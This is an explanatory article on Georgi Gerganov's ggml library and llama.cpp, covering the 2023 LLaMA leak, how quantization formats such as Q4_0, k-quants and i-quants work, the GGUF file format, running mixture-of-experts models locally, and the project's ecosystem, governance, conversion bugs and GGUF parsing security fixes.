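# ggml.ai and llama.cpp: Georgi Gerganov's software for running open-weight AI models on ordinary computers

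## From speech recognition to LLaMA on a laptop, September 2022 to June 2023

llama.cpp is a free program that runs large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, on laptops, desktop computers and phones. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released it on 10 March 2023. At the time most people could reach a capable language model only through the servers of the company that had trained it, and that company could filter, price or withdraw the service as it liked. Someone who runs a model with llama.cpp needs no account and, once the files are on the disk, no internet connection. The model's maker also loses any practical say over what that person does with it, which is how a programmer's side project came to matter in arguments about AI policy.

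### Weights, tokens and memory

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Training a large model takes a data centre. Running the trained model to produce output, called inference, takes far less computing power, and anyone who has the weights can do it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Local inference means running a model on one's own machine instead of a provider's servers.

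During inference, the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The computer passes the text so far through layers of multiplications with the weights, picks the next token, appends it, and repeats the process. Each new token requires nearly all of the model's billions of weights. They don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the processor has to fetch them from main memory again for every token.

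A home computer's memory limits both the size of the model it can run and the speed at which it can generate text. A model with about 6.7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, occupies 13.4 GB, which is more than many laptops can spare. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, so a laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB a second can generate at most about seven tokens a second, however fast its processor is.

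Quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, raises both limits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the weights become less precise and the model loses some accuracy. Small groups of weights share a scale factor that restores their approximate size, which might bring the average to 4.5 bits per weight. The same model then takes 3.8 GB, and the maximum speed rises to about 26 tokens a second. *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?*, an essay from spring 2023, put the actual speed of a model this size at around 16 tokens a second on an M2 MacBook Pro.

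The speed surprised people who knew how much faster data-centre chips are. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained it in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted that August. Nvidia's A100, a standard data-centre chip, does arithmetic roughly 200 times as fast as Apple's M2 (the two makers' figures are not in quite the same units), but its memory is only about 20 times as fast (1,935 GB a second against 100). When one person generates one stream of text, the arithmetic units are mostly idle, waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so the A100's advantage is nearer 20 times than 200. A provider with many customers can read the weights once for a whole batch of requests, an advantage that a single user at home doesn't have.

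### ggml and whisper.cpp

Gerganov studied physics, earned a master's degree in medical physics and then went to work in software. He had programmed as a hobby since high school.

In September 2022 Gerganov was writing ggml, a small C library for the array arithmetic that neural networks need. He told the podcast Changelog in March 2023 that he had no great interest in neural networks and called himself "a non-AI-believer". He wanted a change from C++, and he wanted the library to control memory strictly and use several processor cores at once. He took inspiration from LibNC, a similar library by the French programmer Fabrice Bellard. To test ggml, he followed an illustrated tutorial and used the library to implement GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. It worked, but almost nobody took an interest when he posted it online.

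A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, with its weights. Gerganov compared OpenAI's code with his own and estimated that he had already written about 90% of what Whisper needed. He then wrote whisper.cpp, which loads OpenAI's weights unchanged and does the calculations in C, where OpenAI used Python. It was about ten thousand lines long, and a user could download it, build it with one command and start transcribing. On Apple computers it also used Accelerate, Apple's own mathematics library, for the largest multiplications, while the usual Python tools at the time made poor use of Apple's new chips.

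Jerod Santo, one of the podcast's hosts, had transcribed an episode with OpenAI's version in about 20 hours; whisper.cpp transcribed the same episode in four or five minutes. The comparison shows how long each program took for a user who followed the instructions, but it is not a fair measure of the code. Santo said he might have set up OpenAI's version badly, and Gerganov pointed out that the two programs used different search methods by default, with OpenAI's doing much more work for each word.

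whisper.cpp stayed in use after its successor overtook it. In August 2024 llamafile, a project that packs models and the code to run them into single executable files, added speech recognition based on it, and Willison reported that the smallest Whisper model got through a recording of nearly eleven minutes in 11 seconds.

### Meta's model gets out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the models' small size as a help to researchers who lacked large computing facilities. The smallest, which is the model in the example above, had 7 billion weights (more exactly, 6.7 billion), and the largest had 65 billion. The 13-billion model, usually written 13B, caught people's attention because the LLaMA paper said it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size and could run on a single graphics processor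 (GPU). Willison (2023) quoted this claim in *Introducing LLaMA* on the day of the announcement.

Researchers had to apply for the weights through a form, Meta decided case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. This arrangement lasted about a week, until someone posted a link to a BitTorrent copy on the message board 4chan on 3 March. Someone else proposed, on Meta's code page, adding the link to the official download instructions. Meta sent takedown requests, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, removed the copies on its site, but BitTorrent has no central host that could remove the files. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Fortune, 2023) noted on 8 March that Meta had told reporters it would continue with open research despite the leak.

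Having the files was not the same as being able to use them. Meta's code required PyTorch, the standard Python toolkit for neural networks, and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its own GPUs, so a Mac was no use. The instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository also split the larger models into several parallel processes, one for each GPU. (The 13B model got two, despite the paper's remark about a single GPU.)

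| Model | GPUs in Meta's example | Size at 16 bits | Size in llama.cpp's 4-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 13 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13B | 2 | 24 GB | 7.8 GB |
| 33B, often called 30B | 4 | 60 GB | 19.5 GB |
| 65B | 8 | 120 GB | 38.5 GB |

### An evening's work

Shortly before LLaMA appeared, Gerganov had been trying out 4-bit quantization in ggml for Whisper. He calculated that even the 65B model would need only about 40 GB at 4 bits, which a well-equipped MacBook could hold. LLaMA's design was also close to that of GPT-J, an earlier open model that ggml could already run. So after work on Friday 10 March, he modified his GPT-J code and published the result.

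In the README, the repository's introductory page, Gerganov wrote that the goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization. He added that he had "hacked" the program together in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). The program came without weights, which users had to get from Meta or from the leak. When the podcast hosts asked him about Meta's terms, he said he had filled in the form and was not distributing the model.

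It did work. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 7B model on his laptop that same night and the 13B model the next morning. He had thought it would be years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware. Stable Diffusion, the image generator in his title, had set off a rush of experimentation after its open release in August 2022, and he expected language models to do the same.

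Willison's working notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, give a better idea of what the models could do. After a 240 GB download, he ran one script to convert the 7B weights to ggml's format and another to quantize them, which shrank the file from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. The model got Neil Armstrong's age, middle initial and landing date right when he had it continue a sentence about the first man on the moon. When he asked for punning names for a coffee shop run by otters, it listed pairs of other animals. The 13B model, given beavers instead, soon got stuck repeating the word "Beaver". Meta had not trained LLaMA to follow instructions, so it could only continue a text, and Willison had not yet found a way to make it summarize anything. The comparison with GPT-3 was based on Meta's benchmarks of the full-precision model, not the 4-bit version on Willison's laptop.

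Other people tried smaller machines. Rickard (2023), in *Local LLaMA on a Mac M1*, ran the 13B model on 12 March and counted a little under 1,000 lines in the code. The same day Artem Andreenko ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer on a single circuit board, at about ten seconds per token. The board had 4 GB of memory for a 3.9 GB model, which probably accounts for much of the slowness. On 13 March Anish Thite ran the 7B model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, a rate at which a short paragraph would take most of an hour. These were stunts, and the people doing them knew it, but before the end of March *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* reported the 7B model running at one token per second on a Pixel 5, an older phone.

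### The model that seemed to fit in 6 GB

On 31 March, three weeks after the release, a user reported in a widely read discussion on the project's GitHub page that the 30B model, a file of about 20 GB, was now running in less than 6 GB of memory. The low figure on the memory meter resulted from an improvement that volunteers had just made to llama.cpp. Some readers misread it as evidence that the model needed only a fraction of its weights for any given piece of text, which would have been a considerable discovery about neural networks.

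Until then, the program had loaded a model in the usual way, by reading the file from disk and copying the contents into its own memory. The operating system also kept recently read files in spare memory, called the file cache, so the same weights could take up space twice. The volunteers replaced this with memory mapping, which lets a program treat a file on disk as if it were already part of the program's memory. The operating system loads each part of the file into the file cache only when the program reads it, and the program uses it there without making a copy.

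Justine Tunney (2023), who wrote much of the change, credited an anonymous contributor called Slaren with the first working version, which covered only the 7B model. Meta had split the larger models into interleaved pieces that could not be mapped into memory as they were. Tunney redesigned the file format to join the pieces, which meant every user had to convert their files. The project later replaced that format too, with GGUF. In the note to *Make loading weights 10-100x faster*, the llama.cpp change that introduced the redesigned format, Tunney promised much quicker starts, room for models perhaps twice as large, and several copies of the program sharing one set of weights.

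The monitoring tool htop, which produced the 6 GB figure, underreported memory use because the weights were now in the operating system's file cache, which htop did not count as the program's memory. In *mmap() and the confusion with LLaMa's sparsity*, Sachan traced the error to this omission. The 20 GB were still in use, but people overlooked them because they were listed separately.

Jeremy Howard (2023), who teaches machine learning, showed on 3 April why the exciting explanation could not be right. Thirty billion weights at 4 bits each take up 15 GB before counting any other data, and a model of this type consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which use every number in the matrix. The only exception he found was the table that turns tokens into numbers, a small part of the model from which the program reads single rows. Two days later, Tunney agreed that a model like LLaMA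 needs the whole file as soon as it starts running, and recommended a PC with 32 GB for the 30B model.

A computer with only 6 GB free could still start the model, which must have added to the confusion. But it would have to read the missing 14 GB from disk again for every token, which would take more than four seconds on a drive that reads 3 GB a second. Memory mapping removed a second copy of the model but did not raise the limits on model size or speed.

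### ggml.ai

In March Gerganov had talked about the two projects as fun. He told Changelog that he did not want to spend too much time on them, that he hoped other people would take over much of the work, and that anyone building a serious product should probably choose a more established library than ggml. His inbox was full of proposals, though, and he said he might try one idea for getting more people involved.

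By June Gerganov had a company, ggml.ai, to support the development of ggml. It raised pre-seed money (the earliest outside investment, usually made before a company has anything to sell) from Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, an investor who often worked with him. On its website, *GGML*, the company set out three principles. It would keep the code small and simple. It would develop in the open and release the library and related projects under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. It would also "explore and have fun", with contributors free to try crazy ideas.

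Openness was one of the company's principles, but it said it might later develop extensions under a commercial licence. It did not describe any. It called this approach "open core", the usual name for a business that gives away a basic product and charges for additions. The MIT licence cannot be withdrawn from code already released, so commercial terms could apply only to new work, and anyone unhappy with the company's direction could develop the existing code independently.

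ggml.ai did not publish how much Friedman and Gross invested, what share they received or how many people it employed. Those figures remained private when Hugging Face bought the company in 2026.

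## How models were made to fit ordinary computers, 2023 to 2026

llama.cpp had 4-bit quantization from its first evening. Contributors then spent much of the next year finding ways to lose less of the model at the same file size, and the result is a long list of formats with names like Q4_0 and Q3_K_S. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight. The rest of the name identifies the method of rounding.

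### Rounding in blocks

Q4_0, the oldest format, divides the weights into blocks of 32. Each weight becomes a whole number *q* between −8 and 7, which takes four bits, and the block gets one scale *s*. To restore a weight, the program multiplies *s* by *q*.

A block of only four weights, for example, might hold 0.23, −0.80, 0.04 and 0.57. The code in ggml finds the weight furthest from zero, −0.80, and divides it by −8 to get a scale of 0.1. Dividing each weight by 0.1 and rounding gives 2, −8, 0 and 6, and multiplying these by 0.1 gives 0.2, −0.8, 0 and 0.6. The −0.80 is recovered exactly, 0.23 and 0.57 are each off by 0.03, and 0.04 becomes 0.

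The range has no +8, so a weight of 0.79 in this block would come back as 0.7. The early code did not use −8 either. llama.cpp's *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization* brought −8 into use. It described the gain as "a bit of a freebie", since existing programs could read the new files.

Storing 32 weights at 4 bits each takes 128 bits. At first, their shared scale took another 32 bits, for an average of 5 bits per weight. Twelve days after the release, a contributor to a discussion on GitHub (2023) suggested halving the scale to 16 bits, since LLaMA's own weights had only 16. With a 16-bit scale, the total is 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

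The block size is a compromise between accuracy and storage. One unusually large weight forces a large scale on its whole block, so every other weight in the block is rounded more coarsely. Smaller blocks confine this error to fewer weights but need more scales, and blocks of 16 would put Q4_0 back at 5 bits per weight. Using more bits for the weights themselves also reduces the error. One more bit per weight roughly halves the distance between neighbouring values, and because the average squared rounding error is a twelfth of that distance squared, it falls to about a quarter.

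Q4_1 adds an offset *m*, the smallest weight in the block, and restores each weight as *s* × *q* + *m*, with *q* running from 0 to 15. The sixteen values then cover exactly the block's range, which helps when the weights are not centred on zero. In the example, the scale shrinks to 0.091, and the four weights are restored as 0.205, −0.80, 0.022 and 0.57. The offset takes another 16 bits per block, which raises the average to 5 bits per weight. Q5_0, Q5_1 and Q8_0 use the same two methods with 5 or 8 bits.

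### k-quants

llama.cpp's developers mostly judge a format by perplexity. They run the model over a fixed text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a good format raises the figure very little above that of the unquantized model.

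By this measure, Q4_1 gained little from its extra size. The *llama-quantize* manual page, which the Linux distribution Debian generates from the program's help text, lists a rise of 0.47 for Q4_0 on Meta's Llama-3-8B and 0.45 for Q4_1, whose file is 10% larger. Q4_K_S, a k-quant almost exactly as large as Q4_0, has a rise of only 0.27.

Iwan Kawrakow, a contributor to the project, introduced the k-quants in June 2023. They use fewer bits for the scales, which are also chosen more carefully. In Q4_K, a super-block of 256 weights contains eight groups of 32. Each group has its own scale and offset, as in Q4_1, but these are quantized to 6 bits each, and two 16-bit numbers shared by the whole super-block restore them. Modular, whose software reads the same format, lists the super-block's fields on its documentation page *block_Q4_K*. They add up to 144 bytes: 128 for the weights, 12 for the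 scales and offsets, and 4 for the shared numbers. That is 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0, which has no offsets.

The layout varies with the bit count. The 5-bit format also has eight groups of 32. The 2-, 3- and 6-bit formats have sixteen groups of 16, and the 3- and 6-bit formats have no offsets.

The careful choice of scales existed only as source code until Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wrote it out as an algorithm. The program starts with plain rounding, as in Q4_1. It then tries slightly different scales, rounds the weights again with each, and works out which *s* and *m* would minimize the weighted squared error for those rounded values, that is, the sum of

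*w* × (*x* − (*s* × *q* + *m*))²

over the group, where *x* is the original weight and *w* its importance. Once the *q* values are fixed this is an ordinary straight-line regression with an exact solution, so each attempt is cheap. ggml's code for the 2-bit format makes sixteen attempts per group and keeps the best. The importance *w* depends on the size of the weight, which is a rough guide to how much an error there would matter.

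For the four weights above, with no offset and equal importance, the search can choose a scale of 0.114, which gives the whole numbers 2, −7, 0 and 5. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.23, −0.80, 0 and 0.57, so three of the four weights are now right to two decimal places. The squared error drops from 0.0034 to 0.0016, although the block uses a narrower range of whole numbers than before.

The final S, M or L (small, medium or large) describes the mixture of formats in the file. Q3_K_S uses 3-bit blocks almost throughout, whereas Q3_K_L stores several layers in 5- or 6-bit blocks. The Qwen developers' guide *llama.cpp* explains that formats are mixed because a good mixture lowers the error a lot while using slightly more storage.

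Scales and mixtures together raise a file's average bits per weight well above the digit in its name. According to *quantize*, llama.cpp's guide to its quantization tool, Llama 3.1 8B averages 3.64 bits in Q3_K_S, 4.30 in Q3_K_L and 4.89 in Q4_K_M, so a "3-bit" file can be nearly as large as a "4-bit" one.

### i-quants and calibration data

A 2-bit weight has only four possible values, and even a careful search leaves large errors. Debian's list gives a perplexity rise of 3.5 for Q2_K, compared with 0.18 for Q4_K_M. Kawrakow began adding the i-quants in January 2024 to try to make quantization at around 2 bits usable.

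The i-quants rely on calibration data. A separate tool runs the unquantized model over sample text and records how large the inputs to each part of the model are. Even a large error in a weight has little effect on the output if the weight usually multiplies an input near zero, but a small error spreads through the model when the inputs are large. llama.cpp calls these measurements an importance matrix and uses them, instead of the weight's own size, to estimate how much each weight matters. The lowest-bit i-quants also store weights in groups of four or eight, each as a reference to a table of permitted patterns, instead of rounding each weight separately.

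According to third-party documentation hosted by Mintlify, i-quants are better than k-quants at 2 and 3 bits and about equal at 4. That fits how the method works, since there is less error to redistribute at 4 bits. llama.cpp's tool also accepts an importance matrix for k-quants and the oldest formats, and the guide highly recommends using one.

Table lookups take time, especially on slower processors. While developing llama.cpp's *IQ4_XS*, a format with 4.25 bits per weight, Kawrakow tried a 3-bit i-quant for some layers. Generation on an Apple M2 Max fell from 28.8 to 21.7 tokens a second, and he dropped the idea, although an Nvidia card ran slightly faster.

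The smallest formats also save less space than their names suggest. IQ1_S nominally takes 1.56 bits per weight, but the IQ1_S file of Llama 3.1 8B in llama.cpp's guide averages 2.00 because some parts of the model stay at higher precision.

### What the rounding costs

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which matters to users only indirectly. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) tested thirteen formats of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five benchmarks as well as perplexity: GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). Kurt measured speed on a server with two Intel processors and 96 cores.

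| Format | File size | Average score | GSM8K | Perplexity | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 | 2.83 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 | 9.91 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 | 6.52 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 68.78 | 74.07 | 7.81 | 7.93 |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 GB | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 | 4.36 |
| Q4_1 | 5.1 GB | 68.79 | 76.04 | 7.72 | 6.80 |
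| Q4_K_S | 4.7 GB | 69.17 | 77.33 | 7.62 | 4.65 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 | 5.12 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 69.92 | 79.08 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Q5_1 | 6.1 GB | 69.73 | 78.47 | 7.43 | 6.33 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.6 GB | 69.02 | 75.66 | 7.43 | 5.98 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 GB | 69.36 | 78.54 | 7.40 | 6.85 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 GB | 69.23 | 78.17 | 7.35 | 6.33 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 | 5.03 |

The 4-bit k-quants shrink the file by around 70% and lose about 0.3 points on average. Q3_K_S loses 4 points, with arithmetic dropping by more than 9, general knowledge by about 4, and HellaSwag by less than 1. Arithmetic may drop most because it takes several steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer.

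Most of the other differences are too small to mean much. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of a little over one point, so the 9-point drop is real, but the gain from storing the model in Q5_0 could easily be chance. Kurt warns against reading that gain as an improvement. The paper still recommends Q5_0 over Q6_K and Q8_0, partly because its average is higher by 0.7 and 0.5 points respectively, which is little stronger as evidence. On perplexity, the three formats rank in the order their sizes would suggest.

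The GSM8K scores in the table count an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. The paper's appendix also reports scores under a stricter rule that requires the expected layout as well. Under that rule, the 16-bit model scores 24.6, Q4_K_M 14.5 and Q5_0 37.7. These gaps are far larger than the standard errors. Quantization evidently changed how the model laid out its answers, even when it got as many problems right. This could matter to anyone whose software has to read those answers.

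The speeds do not follow file size as closely as the memory argument predicts. Q4_K_M is 3.3 times smaller than the 16-bit file but only 1.8 times faster, and Q5_0 is faster than the smaller Q4_0. At 2.83 tokens a second, the 16-bit model read about 45 GB a second from memory, a small part of what such a server can supply, so something other than memory bandwidth was probably limiting its speed. On the hardware in llama.cpp's own guide, a model of the same size ran at 29 tokens a second at 16 bits, 51 in Q8_0 and 72 in Q4_K_M. Unpacking the weights also takes work, which may explain why the smaller Q3_K_S ran at only 70.

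That work is most noticeable when the model reads a prompt. The program handles many prompt tokens in one pass through the weights, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic. In Kurt's test, only Q4_0 and the two 4-bit k-quants processed the prompt faster than the 16-bit file. Speculative decoding uses the same approach to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

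Kurt tested only one small model and did not test i-quants, 2-bit formats or an importance matrix. None of the five benchmarks measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Other models, including newer generations, may well tolerate rounding differently. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K* on GitHub, Kawrakow found that rounding harmed Llama 3.1 70B noticeably more than Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size from a year earlier. The newer model needed about one more bit per weight to keep the error as low.

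### One file for many machines

The early file formats were hard to extend to new kinds of models. They stored a model's settings, such as the number of layers, as a list of unlabeled values in a fixed order, so adding a setting broke existing files. Nothing in a file identified the model's design, so a program that failed to load it could not give a useful error message. Each design also needed its own conversion script.

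The project replaced these formats with GGUF in August 2023, the date given in *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. A GGUF file starts with a short header, followed by named settings that include the model's design, its licence, the tokenizer's vocabulary and usually a template for laying out a chat. An index then lists the name, shape, number format and position of each array of weights, and the weights themselves fill the rest of the file. Because the settings have names, developers can add new ones and older programs can skip them. The index records a number format for each array, so one file can mix formats, as Q4_K_M does. The weights start at regular boundaries so that memory mapping still works.

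A user therefore needs one file and one program. The specification in ggml's documentation also covers adapters, which are small files of weight changes that give a model a new skill or style without a second full copy. llama.cpp can also apply control vectors, which shift the model's internal values in a chosen direction while it runs, for instance to make its tone more cheerful.

The same file runs on different kinds of chips because ggml separates the description of a calculation from the code that carries it out. Each backend supplies that code for one kind of hardware. llama.cpp's *Releases* page offers builds for Apple's chips, for Nvidia cards through CUDA, for AMD cards through ROCm or HIP, and for Intel hardware through SYCL and OpenVINO. Vulkan, a graphics standard that most makers support, covers many of the rest. There are also builds for Android, Qualcomm's Adreno graphics processors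 and IBM mainframes. If a backend lacks an operation, ggml can usually run that step on the main processor.

### Very large models

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 249 GB in Q4_K_M, according to llama.cpp's guide. A computer whose memory delivers 100 GB a second could produce at most one token every two and a half seconds with it. Better rounding could not have made a model like this pleasant to use at home, and a change in how developers designed models helped more than rounding did.

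A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its layers into many alternative parts, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token. At 4.5 bits per weight, the whole model takes about 377 GB. The weights for one token take about 21 GB, so reading them at the same 100 GB a second allows nearly five tokens a second. Although R1 is much larger than Llama 3.1 405B, it could run about twelve times as fast.

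All 377 GB must still be accessible, because the router may pick different experts for the next token. Few graphics cards hold nearly that much, but ordinary memory is cheaper and a server board can take a lot of it. Offloading therefore puts the parts that every token passes through in the graphics card's fast memory and keeps the experts in ordinary memory, where the main processor can do their arithmetic.

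The division suits these models because their shared parts are small. In Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a conversion of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the experts hold 2.72 trillion of the 2.78 trillion weights. The file stores the experts at about 2.6 bits per weight and most of the rest at 4.5, since an error in a shared layer affects every token. The whole file is roughly 930 GB, but everything outside the experts takes up only about 35 GB, which a single 48 GB workstation card could hold.

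Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 is smaller, with about a trillion weights. Moonshot trained it to tolerate 4-bit rounding and released its experts in 4-bit form. To match them, the conversion in Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* uses a patched version of Q4_0, the oldest format, for the experts and Q8_0 for everything else. When a model has been trained to tolerate rounding, searching for better scales afterward can recover little accuracy.

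That file is 584 GB, not counting the working memory needed for a conversation. A machine with 768 GB would hold it, but that is a server or an expensive workstation, roughly midway between the MacBook of March 2023 and a data centre. llama.cpp can also split a model across several smaller machines on a network, and Debian's copy of the project's build settings shows this feature switched on in the official Mac version. Each token normally has to pass through the machines in turn, so adding a second computer makes room for a larger model but doesn't make it faster for a single user.

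## Who builds on llama.cpp and who owns it, 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 llama.cpp was a little under 1,000 lines of code, written by one man. By January 2026 the copy that Debian packages had about 378,000 lines of C and C++. Many people ran it without knowing, because it came inside other programs.

### The server and the programs around it

The first version of llama.cpp took a prompt in a terminal and printed a continuation, which was awkward for other software to use. During 2023 contributors added a server, now called llama-server, that loads a model once and then answers requests over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. It accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's paid service, so a developer whose program uses OpenAI can often switch to a local model by changing one address. The llama.cpp README, *LLM inference in C/C++*, gives a single command that downloads a model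 from Hugging Face and starts the server.

The server can batch several users' requests, which gives an office with one good machine some of the advantage of a data centre. It later gained a browser chat page, support for Anthropic's request format, and a tool that lets the model run commands on the computer. Since the release of 4 December 2026, long-running commands such as builds and downloads have been able to run in the background, according to Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.1リリース* (2026).

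With other programs, the user mostly doesn't need to know any of this. Ollama, which Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released in July 2023, fetches models by short names from its own library and calculates how much of a model fits on the graphics card. By July 2026 it had nearly nine million users and had raised $65 million. LM Studio is a free but closed-source desktop program with a window for finding models and chatting with them. llamafile, which Tunney began with Mozilla, combines the model and the program in one file, so it needs no installation. Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”* that Gerganov's team had mostly left packaging to such tools. In 2025, however, the team released LlamaBarn, a small menu-bar program for the Mac.

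Programmers also used ggml for image generation (stable-diffusion.cpp) and speech synthesis (bark.cpp). Gerganov wrote llama.vim and llama.vscode, plugins that complete code in Vim and VS Code.

### Ollama and the question of credit

The MIT licence has few conditions, but it requires people who redistribute code to include the copyright notice. In March 2024 a user complained on Ollama's GitHub page that Ollama's downloadable programs did not contain llama.cpp's notice. The complaint was still open more than a year later. Critics also disliked how little Ollama said about llama.cpp. Ollama's README mentioned the project in one line near the bottom.

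Ollama's developers pointed to that line, and to the time they spent patching llama.cpp so that it ran smoothly for their users. They also planned to move to their own engines, and released the first in May 2025 for models that accept images as well as text. They wanted to keep each model's code separate so that a change for one could not break another.

Ollama had written its own model code for the new engine, but the engine still did its arithmetic with ggml, Gerganov's library, which makes models run fast on many kinds of chips. The announcement thanked ggml's developers. The missing notice is the stronger complaint, because the licence requires it and a text file is easy to add, whereas how prominently to thank someone is a matter of manners.

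Separate engines also led to incompatible model files. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the files that llama.cpp's developers had prepared did not load in Ollama, whose copy of ggml had diverged from the original.

### Who writes the code

Slaren, whose first version of memory mapping appeared in March 2023, later wrote much of the backend system. Johannes Gäßler wrote much of the code for Nvidia cards. Xuan-Son Nguyen, who works on the server and on image input, came across llama.cpp in early 2023 as a final-year student in France, according to a post on Hugging Face's site (2026).

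Gerganov remained central to llama.cpp. In February 2026 the project's *CODEOWNERS* file, which assigns parts of the code to people, listed him as the only owner of the core of ggml and the default owner of the main llama.cpp source directory. It assigned most of the files that define models to one contributor, who goes by CISC.

llama.cpp's *CONTRIBUTING.md* defines three roles. Contributors have no special rights, collaborators look after the code they own, and maintainers merge changes once the owners approve. There is no vote, and maintainers can close a proposal for any reason. If a proposal's author does not intend to stay involved, whoever merges it must take responsibility for it. The reasoning is that most of the work on a feature comes after it is merged.

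In January 2026 the same rules barred code that was mostly AI-generated, even if a person had edited it. Gerganov himself wrote in June that he had used a local model, Qwen3.6-27B, almost daily for small tasks, and would use it more if he spent less time reviewing other people's changes (quoted by Willison). AI-generated code adds to that review work. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) reported that by November the team was bringing language models into its own development work while trying to keep control of the design.

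Much of the work is adding support for new models. Each design needs code that repeats its calculations exactly, and if the model's developer doesn't help, volunteers have to read the original Python and rewrite it. Some developers now arrange support before release so that people can run a model on the day it appears. Google did this with Gemma 3 in March 2025, and OpenAI did it with gpt-oss. By November 2026 llama.cpp supported more than 150 variants of model design.

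Kawrakow, who wrote the k-quants and the first i-quants, stopped contributing to llama.cpp in 2024 and continued in ik_llama.cpp, a fork, or separately developed copy of the code. There he developed more formats, including the IQ2_K family, and made the software faster on ordinary processors and when offloading mixture-of-experts models. llama.cpp could not read files in the new formats when he introduced them. The fork properly supports only ordinary processors and fairly recent Nvidia cards. Kawrakow asks people in the README not to report problems with AMD or Apple graphics unless they are willing to help fix them.

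### Models that run, but run wrongly

Because so many programs rely on llama.cpp, its mistakes spread to all of them. The mistakes that are hardest to notice produce no error message. llama.cpp has to reproduce each model's tokenizer, arithmetic and chat template, and if one of these is slightly off, the model still writes fluent text but gives slightly worse answers.

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. Within days users noticed that the GGUF versions gave worse answers than the originals, even to simple sums such as 3333 + 777. The fault was in the tokenizer, which cuts text into chunks by a fixed rule before it looks up tokens. Llama 3's rule allows at most three digits in a chunk, so "3333" should become "333" and "3". llama.cpp applied an older rule that kept all the digits together, and the next step paired them as "33" and "33". Both are valid tokens, but Llama 3 had not learned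 arithmetic on numbers split that way.

On 29 April the developers merged a fix that gave each new GGUF file a label identifying the right rule for splitting text. Existing files had no label, so people who had published conversions had to redo them, and everyone else had to download the new versions. When someone loaded an old file, llama.cpp printed a warning in capital letters that the output would be worse.

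In March 2026 Gerganov thought that faults of this kind were still the main reason local models disappointed people who used them as coding agents. An agent needs a harness, the program that gives the model its task and carries out the actions the model outputs. The harness builds a prompt, a template puts it in the format the model requires, and the inference program runs the model, with different people writing each part. Gerganov wrote that what a user sees is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way" somewhere along this chain.

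The Llama 3 episode supports this view, and so does Gerganov's own experience in June, when he was getting useful work out of Qwen3.6-27B with a harness he had stripped of nearly everything. The view is also convenient for him, since it takes some of the blame off the models and his life's work is running them locally. It also implies that a local model's poor score may partly reflect how the model was converted.

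The release of 4 December 2026 fixed another such error, which had silently corrupted the expert weights of gpt-oss during conversion. Local Model Watch advised people to convert their copies again.

### Files and requests that do harm

Other flaws put the user's machine at risk. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that data fits into the memory set aside for it. People often download GGUF files from strangers. These files include counts and lengths that set how much the program reads, and a malicious file can contain false ones. If the program doesn't check them, it may write past the end of the memory set aside, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control.

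In January 2024 Neil Archibald of the software company Databricks reported several flaws of this type in the code that reads GGUF. ggml's developers merged fixes within a week, before Databricks published the details in March. Researchers at Cisco's Talos group found more flaws in the same code around the same time.

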